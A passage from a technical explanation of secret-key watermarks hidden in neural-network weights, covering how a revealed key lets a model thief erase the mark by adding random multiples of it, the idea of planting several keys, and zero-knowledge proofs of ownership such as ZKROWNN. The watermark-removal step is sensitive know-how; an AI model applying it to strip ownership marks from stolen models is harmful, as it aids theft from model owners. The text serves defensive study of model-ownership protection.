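As with the cosine key, each black-box test exposes z to the thief's server. A thief who knows z can add a random multiple of it to each row, which destroys the coincidence and changes the weights by only about 1/√n of their size. Anyone else who learns the key can do the same to their own copy, so the owner can count on a revealed key for one dispute at most.

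An owner could plant several keys and reveal one each time they prove ownership. Every extra key removes another direction from the rows and makes the sum-of-squares test more effective. By the earlier estimate, ten keys in the layer with a million inputs would raise that test's advantage from 0.9 to about 9 percentage points.

Bogdanov and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs instead. The owner would prove that they know a list of signs z for which Az is almost zero, and could also prove that z matches the dated commitment, all without revealing z. They could repeat this in any number of disputes, and the old proofs would not help anyone make a new one. The proof should also name the claimant and the case, so that nobody can present a copy as their own.

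General zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because the check is simple. Computing Az takes about 200,000 additions and subtractions for the Fashion-MNIST layer and about a billion for the larger layer. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, existing software for a related kind of proof. It proves a watermark's presence with a short message that anyone can check using a public key.

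Such a proof needs the suspect model's first layer as an input. Like trigger sets, it therefore does not help an owner who can only query a thief's service.
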